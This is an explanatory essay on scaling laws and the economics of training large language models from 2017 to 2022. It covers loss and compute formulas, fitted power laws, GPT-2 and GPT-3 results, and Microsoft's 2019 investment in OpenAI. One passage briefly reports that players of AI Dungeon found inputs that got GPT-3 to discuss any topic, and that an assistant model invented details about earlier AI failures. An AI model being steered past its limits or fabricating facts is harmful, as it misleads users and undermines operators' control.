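# Belief in scaling laws and the funding of large language models, 2020 to 2022

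## What it meant to bet on larger language models

A language model is a computer program that takes in some text and estimates what comes next. Between 2020 and 2022 a few laboratories, including OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, spent heavily on making these programs larger. Measurements on small models suggested that larger ones would do better, by an amount researchers could calculate beforehand. Most investors and many researchers did not act on those measurements. To judge who reasoned well, we need to know which beliefs the laboratories held, because "scaling will work" covers several, and a sensible person might hold some without the others.

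### How a language model learns

A model reads text in fragments called tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe their scheme as a middle ground between characters and words. Common words get their own tokens, and rare words are split into pieces. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, a computer compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, repeats this over a very large collection of text. The text supplies the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

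GPT-2 was a base model, meaning that it had gone through pretraining and nothing more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI described it as a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to predict the next word from 8 million web pages. In one demonstration, OpenAI gave it the opening of an invented news story about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued: "the scientist named the population, after their distinctive horn, Ovid's Unicorn." The input contained no question or instruction, and the output just continued the article. This took ten attempts, according to *In the wake of Ovid's unicorn*, an article from the University of California, Santa Barbara. OpenAI also listed the model's typical failures, which included writing about fires burning under water.

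Researchers score such a model by its loss. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the whole text:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

If the model gave the true token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If the probability was one in a hundred, it adds 4.61. A lower loss therefore means better predictions. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

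The cost of training depends on two numbers, the count of parameters (N) and the count of tokens that the model sees in training (D). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the arithmetic. To process one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4N. Over the whole of training this gives the training compute:

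C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out some smaller terms, such as the one that grows with the length of the passage the model processes at once. For example, training a model of GPT-2's size on 23 billion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, or 2.4 petaflop/s-days. Researchers often use this unit, which is the work that a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in a day. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget must halve the number of training tokens if it doubles the parameters. Researchers call the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss compute-optimal.

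### Why the curves look straight

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. It is usually a power law, so multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the predicted loss by a fixed factor. In a hypothetical example, loss falls by a fifth whenever compute grows tenfold.

| Compute | Loss | Drop from the row above | Log of compute | Log of loss |
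|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | | 0 | 0.699 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.602 |
| 100 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.408 |
| 10,000 | 2.05 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.311 |

The curve's formula is L = 5 × C^(−0.097). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log 5 − 0.097 × log C, which is the equation of a straight line. In the last two columns, the log of loss falls by 0.097 each time the log of compute rises by 1.

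When the same five points are plotted on ordinary axes, four of them crowd against the left edge, and the curve is nearly flat across the remaining nine tenths of the chart. A reader of this chart could fairly say that progress had almost stopped, while a reader of the logarithmic chart could draw a straight line through the points and extend it. Both would be reading the data correctly. Returns do diminish on a power law. The last row uses 9,000 more units of compute than the row above it, and the resulting improvement is about half of what the first 9 extra units produced.

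No real curve of this kind can stay straight forever, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would have some loss left. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends had to level off eventually, though they saw no sign of it yet. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, includes this remaining loss as a floor, L∞, and writes the law as L = L∞ + A × C^(−α). Only the part of the loss above the floor is then straight on logarithmic axes. The floor is hard to detect while losses are still well above it. Adding 1.5 to every loss in the table changes the ratio between one row and the next from a constant 0.8 to 0.846, 0.855, 0.864 and 0.874. With a little noise in the measurements, most people would draw a straight line through those losses.

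Even so, scaling laws are very useful in practice. A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit the curve, and check it against a somewhat larger run before deciding how to spend a large budget. Zhao calls the laws planning tools and warns that they hold for a particular family of models, data and training methods. They are empirical regularities and are not guaranteed to hold outside the measured range.

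### Four claims inside "scaling will work"

Someone who said in 2021 that scaling would work, and who meant it as a reason to invest, was committed to all of the following:

1. Loss will keep falling as the fitted curves predict.
2. Lower loss will bring useful abilities.
3. Companies can turn those abilities into products that people pay for.
4. The laboratory that pays for the training will keep enough of the gain.

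The evidence for falling loss was by far the strongest. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted trends, some of which spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubters could still point out that, in the same paper, Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged they had no solid theory to explain the curves, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them.

A smoothly falling loss did not show when a language model would learn a particular skill, such as addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that models of up to 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit sums right, but accuracy reached 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. A researcher who tested only the smaller models could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that predicting web text does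 not teach arithmetic. The paper explains that loss is an average over all kinds of text, and sums are a tiny part of that text, so accuracy on them can rise suddenly while the average changes smoothly. It compares this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for a day than for a season.

*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) raises the possibility that some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. If an answer counts only when all three of its digits are right, a model that gets each digit right 43 percent of the time scores 8 percent, and one that gets each digit right 93 percent of the time scores 80 percent. If so, the underlying skill grew fairly steadily. Knowing this would have been little help to anyone deciding whether to pay for the larger model, because customers who need correct sums can't use nearly correct ones. Kaplan and colleagues had left open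 whether a lower loss would mean better results on tasks people care about.

A capable model can also be a poor product. By early 2022 few people who had used GPT-3 doubted that it could write, translate and summarise. But Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI's only commercial product, paid access to GPT models including GPT-3, had a serious problem because customers often could not get the text they wanted. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might carry on with similar phrases about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was predicting what would follow if the request were text on a random webpage. Base models normally work this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, warns at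 the start that making a model larger does not in itself make it more likely to do what the user wants. So a person could have been thoroughly impressed by GPT-3 and still have seen no business in it, at least until someone found a way to make it follow instructions.

There were other reasons for the same doubt. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. They also show a 52-billion-parameter assistant inventing details about the failures of earlier AI systems. Both problems give a company reason to worry about putting its name on a product. The doubt has continued with later models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than a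 tenth.

Finally, a product can sell well and still earn its maker little profit. A published scaling law is as useful to a rival as to the laboratory that discovered it. Ganguli and colleagues record that about a year after GPT-3, companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States produced a cluster of models of similar size. An investor could predict from this a large market with thin profits, in which customers gain most of the value and each laboratory has to train the next model just to keep up. Analysts still disagree about this. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note on the company that makes the Claude models, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months. It bases its case for the company on switching costs, the difficulty customers have in removing a tool they have built into their daily work, which loss curves do not measure. Ganguli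 and colleagues, who otherwise make the economic case for large models, say in a footnote that they do not discuss who receives the value.

### Scaling conviction, and paying before the result

Scaling conviction is the strength of a decision maker's belief that larger training runs will keep producing more capable and more valuable models. It amounts to confidence in the whole chain, and a chain is easy to overrate. Suppose that someone gives falling loss a probability of 90 percent, useful abilities 80 percent if the loss does fall, saleable products 70 percent if the abilities come, and a sufficient share for the laboratory 60 percent if the products sell. Each step looks likely, yet the product of the four is 30 percent. Another person, who says 95, 90, 85 and 80, arrives at 58 percent. The two would agree in most conversations about AI and might well make opposite decisions about a large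 cheque. (Whether 30 percent is enough depends on the size of the prize.)

For much of machine learning's history this hardly mattered, because experiments were cheap. Ganguli and colleagues recall that a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI models of about ten years earlier, on a single desktop machine for a few thousand dollars. Estimates of GPT-3's training cost ran to several million dollars, and a run of that size also needs specialised engineers and long preparation. The laboratory must commit nearly all of these resources before it knows what the model can do.

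Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, itself a developer of large models, argue that scaling laws "de-risk" the investment because a laboratory can put in a predictable amount for a relatively predictable return. They are right about a model's loss. They expect a predictable financial return only if someone has found a valuable output that improves smoothly along with the loss, and their own evidence for such an output was a small experiment in which language models made better recommendations as they grew. They also point out that many of the most surprising abilities appear only in large models, so small trial runs cannot show whether the investment will succeed. A cheap experiment could confirm that the loss was predictable, which people doubted least. The rest remained unknown until someone paid for the large run, so the decision to pay had to be based on belief.

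Investors and rivals could instead wait and learn from someone else's spending whether the abilities arrived, but they would then start later and with less experience. The more confident a laboratory was in the chain, the more it expected to lose by waiting. The sums have since grown enormously, but the spending still comes first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

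The people making these decisions did not all need the same links to hold. Laboratories such as OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic chose what to train, and money was only one of their motives. Ganguli and colleagues also cite scientific interest and prestige, and Anthropic's charter, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), obliges it to weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Corporate backers are large technology companies that supply a laboratory with cash or computing power. They can gain even if the laboratory keeps little, as Microsoft could when customers used GPT-3 on its Azure cloud service. Venture investors manage other people's money and earn their return from the shares they hold, so they need the last link, the laboratory's own share of the gain, to hold. Wealthy individuals spend their own money and can back a laboratory for reasons other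 than profit, including worry about where the technology leads. Each of these groups also included people who had never come across the models or the curves, and so had not rejected the bet.

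## 2017 to 2019: early evidence and Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, about six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. Other researchers had been publishing measurements of similar trends since 2017, so that evidence was available to Microsoft. But emails and testimony later disclosed in court suggest that its executives were thinking mostly about Google.

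### Error curves from small models

The first broad measurements came from Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, roughly doubling the amount of training data at each step. For each amount, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error. The experiments used about 50 years of processing time on GPUs, the chips on which most neural networks are trained.

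In all four fields the error fell as a power law, with exponents from about −0.07 to −0.35. An exponent closer to zero means slower improvement. The last two columns below show what some of the measured exponents imply if the trend continues.

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 4.4% | 39,000 times as much |
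| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 8.5% | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |

The rows use different measures of error, so the comparison is rough, but language clearly had the flattest slope. The largest sample for the word models was 40 percent of a collection of about a billion words. Halving their loss from there would have taken about 15 trillion words. Someone using this table in 2017 to decide where to spend money on scale would probably have chosen speech or images. The main advantage of language was that more text was cheap to get.

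Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design moved the whole line down without making it steeper. A new design therefore brought a one-off gain, while more data kept improving results. They recommended scaling as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, which they said depends on "unreliable epiphany".

The results gave reasons for caution. Existing theory predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, far steeper than the measured ones, and nobody could explain the difference. The largest language models also drifted above the line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning, and after more tuning the word models settled on the line or just above it. Their diagnosis may well have been right, but a team that treats every departure from the line as a training fault will rarely find out if the line is wrong.

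Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, dealt with data and model size together. With N for parameters and D for the amount of training data, the core of their formula is:

error ≈ A × D^(−α) + B × N^(−β) + E

The first term is the error from having too little data, the second is the error from having too small a model, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data and an infinitely large model. Rosenfeld and colleagues add a correction for models so small that they can only guess. Suppose the data term is 0.50 and the size term is 0.05. Even an infinitely large model would then reduce the error by only 0.05, so the money should go on data. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the formula to work out which mix of parameters and data reaches a given error with the least compute. Laboratories would later answer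 this compute-optimal question in different ways.

They tested it by fitting the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the full data, then predicting the errors for all larger sizes of model and dataset. The mean deviation was 4.5 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 0.5 percent on a collection of Wikipedia articles. But the largest language model in the study had 41 million parameters, and GPT-2 was nearly forty times that size. The paper came out in September 2019, two months after the Microsoft deal, so it can't have helped bring the deal about.

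### Rising compute

In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), usually known as *AI and Compute*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in total. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years. They calculated the training compute of well-known results by counting operations where they could, and otherwise from the number of chips and the days of training, aiming to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

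OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to people finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and less to better chips. The data did not include performance, so they could not show how the extra compute had affected results. The chart also showed only the work that used the most compute. OpenAI separately listed breakthroughs that used much less, including the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2. Training the model in that paper took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, compared with an estimated 79 for a large translation system.

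The trend also could not last long. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If the cost for the largest runs had grown tenfold a year, it would have reached $1 trillion in five or six years. OpenAI expected cheaper chips to help sustain the trend, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon.

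Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, made the best-known argument for relying on compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He gave no measurements, but drew on examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had tried to program in what people know about the subject, and their methods had lost to large-scale search or learning.

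The essay is persuasive about history, though Sutton chose cases in which computation had won and did not estimate how often it wins. It gave good advice on choosing a research method but was less useful to investors, because its main premise, that computation keeps getting cheaper, gives them some reason to wait. The essay also gave no special place to language models. Its argument applied equally well to training programs to play video games, as OpenAI was doing in 2017 and 2018.

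### GPT-2 and two ways to read a bad translation

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was better evidence about useful abilities. Radford and colleagues trained four models of different sizes on the same web text and tested them on tasks they had not been specifically trained for. The table gives three of the results. In the first test, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in the second, it picks the noun missing from a children's story from ten choices. The last column is the loss per word on Wikipedia articles, converted from the paper's own measure.

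| Parameters | Last word correct | Missing noun correct | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% | 3.62 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% | 3.27 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% | 3.09 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 93.3% | 2.86 |

(OpenAI later corrected the three smaller sizes to 124, 355 and 774 million.)

Scores in two of the columns improve with each increase in model size, while the missing-noun score levels off at about 93 percent. All four models were still improving when training stopped, so they could have learned more from the text. Radford and colleagues thought that their results, though noisier, continued the trends Hestness and colleagues had found past a billion parameters. This was plausible, but hard to establish from four models spanning a thirteenfold range of sizes.

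GPT-2's scores were often poor. It answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, which was 5.3 times as many as the smallest model, but systems that could look up documents got 30 to 50 percent. Its summaries of news stories barely beat three sentences picked at random from the story. In English-to-French translation, it scored 5 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. That was slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. Radford and colleagues wrote that, for practical purposes, the model's performance without further training was "still far from use-able".

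Amodei, who co-wrote the paper and later co-founded Anthropic, recalled his reaction in a conversation with the venture investor Anjney Midha, published as *Improving AI* (2023). He said that if you gave GPT-2 five English sentences with their French translations and then a sixth sentence in English, it would translate the sixth, but terribly. He remembered some people responding, "You made a bot that translates really badly." He and his colleagues thought they were seeing the start of something amazing. They saw no reason for the earlier patterns to stop, and they thought predicting the next word was so rich a task that scaling it up "just absolutely has to work".

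This is a recollection from four years later, by a man whose company depended on the belief and who had by then seen it do well. He may remember being surer than he was. The paper confirms the facts he recalled, but it contains no prediction as strong as "has to work". Radford and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had filtered out non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained, some 500 times less than researchers normally used.

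Amodei also had evidence beyond one bad translation. He had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, and Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 paper with him as first author in which errors fell as a power law with more data. He then co-wrote the study of rising compute. He saw GPT-2 as the continuation of a trend he had followed for years. For people who saw only a single demonstration and had no trend to extrapolate from, "translates really badly" was an accurate description.

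### Microsoft turns OpenAI down

Lawsuits have made public what Microsoft's executives thought of OpenAI in these years. In the most important of them, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

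OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft began with a 2016 agreement under which OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million worth of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). In August 2017, after an OpenAI program had beaten a professional player at the video game Dota 2, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sent his congratulations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied by asking for help to build a program that could play the game in teams of five. He thought it would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices, most of which OpenAI could not pay for.

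Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella in an email that the deal would make sense only if it brought in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently some other way (quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*). He granted that OpenAI's famous backers would give Azure some publicity, but wrote that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

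The question came up again in January 2018, and Nadella was undecided. Musk was telling everyone that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than anyone inside Microsoft or among its customers. But in an email quoted by PC Gamer, he also complained that Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing from the work.

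Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and felt that OpenAI was treating the company as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough either. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had proposed a joint project on extending human intellect but sensed little interest, and he suspected that the Dota work was meant to show "how AI can crush humans".

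Scott and Zander worried that OpenAI would move to Amazon. Scott pictured it leaving "in a huff" and disparaging Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would then produce a major innovation and share it with Microsoft's competitor. Even so, Scott doubted that OpenAI's goodwill was worth the price.

The executives were mainly turning down a customer who wanted a huge discount and offered little in return, as most companies would have. The episode is weak evidence of disbelief in scaling, because nobody in the published emails discusses language models or error curves, and the first GPT paper came out later that year. Altman did offer a bet on compute in general, promising "major new breakthroughs" from a very large amount of it, but he gave the executives no way to check the promise.

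### What changed by 2019

One change was in what OpenAI could offer. Scott testified that he learned over dinner with Altman later in 2018 that OpenAI was setting up a "capped profit" company, in which investors could hold a stake and earn a limited return. He called the structure "surprising and interesting", GeekWire reported from the trial. By 2019 Microsoft could buy part of the company and negotiate rights to the technology, whereas its $300 million in 2017 would have brought it publicity and some goodwill.

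Scott had also changed his mind. On June 12, 2019, he sent Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, an email with the subject line *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). It later became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes it as four pages long and heavily redacted. In the published parts, Scott admits that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed at playing games, and calls that a mistake. He began to take them seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

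His main example was BERT, a Google language model. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train the large version because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". That model had 340 million parameters, about as many as the second-smallest GPT-2. Meanwhile, Google had put BERT into its products and moved on to bigger models. Scott reported that models like BERT had just raised Google's score by ten percentage points on one of the measures Microsoft used to compare search engines, and that Gmail's automatic completion was "getting scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and wrote that the email explained why he wanted to do the deal.

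Scott and Hood then asked the board for $1 billion. In the memo, Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky", because Microsoft lacked the people and experience. He also wanted a customer to run a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, so that its demands would show Microsoft's engineers what to build. Google had such a workload in its own research.

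Gates disagreed. Nadella later testified that Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own". Hood did not object to the deal but was unimpressed by the cap on profits. She wrote on July 14 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, so she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn much more from Azure revenue than from its capped return if OpenAI did well.

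The companies announced the investment that month. Microsoft put in $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion. In return, it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Because Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the partners' money, it could also effectively veto major decisions, including a merger or a change of structure.

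### How much belief the deal needed

Scott worried about being years behind in scale, so he must have believed that scale mattered. He seems to have got this belief from watching Google. Google had trained larger language models, and its search engine and email had improved. This was direct evidence that bigger models brought useful abilities and that a company could build them into products, and Scott hardly needed a fitted curve to see it. The published passages of his email don't mention fitted curves, but so much of the email is blacked out that this is weak evidence that he never thought about them.

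Google's lead explains why Microsoft wanted to spend heavily on large-scale training, but not why the money went to OpenAI, since Gates received the same email and drew the opposite conclusion. According to the board memo, OpenAI would save time. Nadella said in his deposition that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models, the GPT line, more promising than the other approaches of the time.

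Nadella's testimony comes closer than anything else in the record to showing that Microsoft was betting on scaling language models. It is also the least reliable evidence, because he gave it years later, after ChatGPT, as the head of a company that Musk was suing. Scott's email partly supports it, because he too said he changed his mind when the laboratories turned from games to language.

Microsoft's fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon probably mattered less than the emails suggest. This fear was greatest in January 2018, and Microsoft still would not pay. An exclusive contract did remove that risk, which Microsoft must have welcomed.

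Cloud revenue is better documented as a motive. Hood wrote about it before the deal closed, and Zander had applied the same test in 2017 and found that it wasn't met. The prospect of cloud revenue also meant that the investment required less faith. Microsoft could gain as long as OpenAI kept using more of Azure, and Microsoft's engineers would learn to build large training systems even if OpenAI's models disappointed.

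So Microsoft could reasonably sign the deal with much less conviction about scaling than Amodei describes. Its strongest motive looks like fear of Google. A belief in GPT-style models may be why the money went to OpenAI rather than an in-house team, though for that we mostly have Nadella's word. Within six months the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

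## 2020: the scaling-law paper and GPT-3

OpenAI planned GPT-3 with the help of scaling laws that its researchers had measured on much smaller models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using the laws to guide decisions about model size and data. The scaling-law paper came out in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper in May, so anyone could compare the forecast with the result.

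### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Changing the shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with GPT-2's 48 narrower ones. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later ones less well.

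For parameters, tokens and compute, loss followed a power law as long as the other quantities were not holding the model back.

| Quantity | Fitted law | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5.1% | 16% |
| Tokens | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6.4% | 20% |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3.4% | 11% |

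The large constants have no deeper meaning because they depend on how the researchers split text into tokens. The researchers excluded embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each vocabulary token, from N because the trend was cleaner without them.

The compute law matters most for budgeting. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent (a factor of 10^(−0.05), or 0.89), and a thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

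The compute exponent is the smallest because lowering the loss requires a larger model, more tokens per training step and slightly more steps, all at once. According to the separate laws, cutting the loss by 10 percent takes about 4 times the parameters, 1.65 times the tokens per step and 1.15 times the steps. Compute is proportional to the product of these, so it must grow about 7.6 times. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured directly gives a similar figure, 8.2 times.

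The main practical advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was to use most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should therefore train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as many tokens.

This went against common practice, which was to train a model until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it was better to stop when the loss was still about 10 percent above its final level. Compared with training to within 2 percent, a laboratory could reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large and 65 percent less compute. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. (In 2022 DeepMind concluded that this advice gave far too little weight to data.)

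### Where the laws contradict one another

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out a problem with their own advice. If data grows this slowly as models get larger, the models will eventually have too little text to reach the loss that the compute law predicts. The table uses the paper's fitted constants. Its last column gives the lowest loss that the data law allows for each number of tokens, however large the model.

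| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Recommended tokens | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss the data allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the model would have to do better than its data permits, so at least one of the laws must fail before that scale. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the laws start to conflict at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7. They warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move that point a long way.

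They guessed that the crossing might mark the point where a model has learned everything it can reliably learn from text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found the same conflict in image models and tentatively offered a less dramatic explanation. Larger models learn more from each token, so at some size a model will learn nearly everything it can from a single pass through the data. After that, the compute curve would bend to follow the data law, and the best split between parameters and data might change.

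Kaplan and colleagues also had not tuned the methods that stop a model from memorising a small dataset, and they thought they might have missed other settings that affect the trends.

### GPT-3 as a test of the forecast

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type (leaving aside designs that use only some of their parameters for each token). It trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. The usual formula gives the compute:

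6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI followed the direction of its own advice more closely than the exact numbers. For the compute used to train GPT-3, the January formula gives roughly 500 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3 had. But Brown and colleagues did train much larger models on far fewer tokens than was normal. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model, had 355 million parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. With about the same compute, OpenAI trained a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens.

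Brown and colleagues reported that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure", though they also wrote that the curve may bend slightly. The January formula gives a loss of 1.76 at GPT-3's compute. The compute law from the GPT-3 paper, which Henighan and colleagues list with an exponent of 0.048, gives 1.73. These losses differ by less than 2 percent, and Henighan and colleagues thought that the differences in text and passage length between the two studies could alone account for about that much.

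This result supported the forecast. If progress had stopped at the largest models of January, the loss would have been well above 2. But the test could not show whether the loss was approaching a floor. A law with a floor of 0.5 that matches the January law's loss and slope at one petaflop/s-day gives a loss of 1.80 at GPT-3's compute, only about 2 percent above the January law, which has no floor. Henighan and colleagues wrote that they could not meaningfully estimate the floor for language, even with data from the largest language models.

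Brown and colleagues reported how much compute they used to train GPT-3, but not what it cost. A rough calculation shows why public estimates were several million dollars. Suppose a V100, the chip OpenAI used, does 3 × 10¹³ useful operations a second and rents for $1.50 an hour. Training GPT-3 would then take about 2.9 million chip-hours and cost $4.4 million. The cost would double at half that speed, and the estimate leaves out salaries and failed experiments. Together, the seven smaller models that OpenAI trained for comparison used about a seventh as much compute as GPT-3.

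OpenAI had tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model was too expensive. Brown and colleagues instead rescored each test using only questions with no overlap with the training text, and most scores barely changed.

### What improved with size, and what did not

OpenAI tested GPT-3 mainly with few-shot prompting, which means putting worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the model's input without changing its parameters. The table shows results on LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test that OpenAI had also used on GPT-2, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

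| Parameters | LAMBADA, no examples | LAMBADA, few-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7% | 22.0% | 7.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 57.0% | 32.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 78.1% | 42.3% |
| 13 billion | 72.5% | 81.3% | 57.5% |
| 175 billion | 76.2% | 86.4% | 71.2% |

The previous best score on LAMBADA was 68 percent. Some researchers had recently cited this test as evidence of diminishing returns, because doubling model size had raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points. They argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 beat the old record by 8 percentage points without examples in its prompt and by 18 with them.

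The examples were fill-in-the-blank sentences that showed the model it should give exactly one word. They lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. So part of the benefit of size was that a large model could use a better prompt. A researcher who tried the prompt only on small models would have rejected it.

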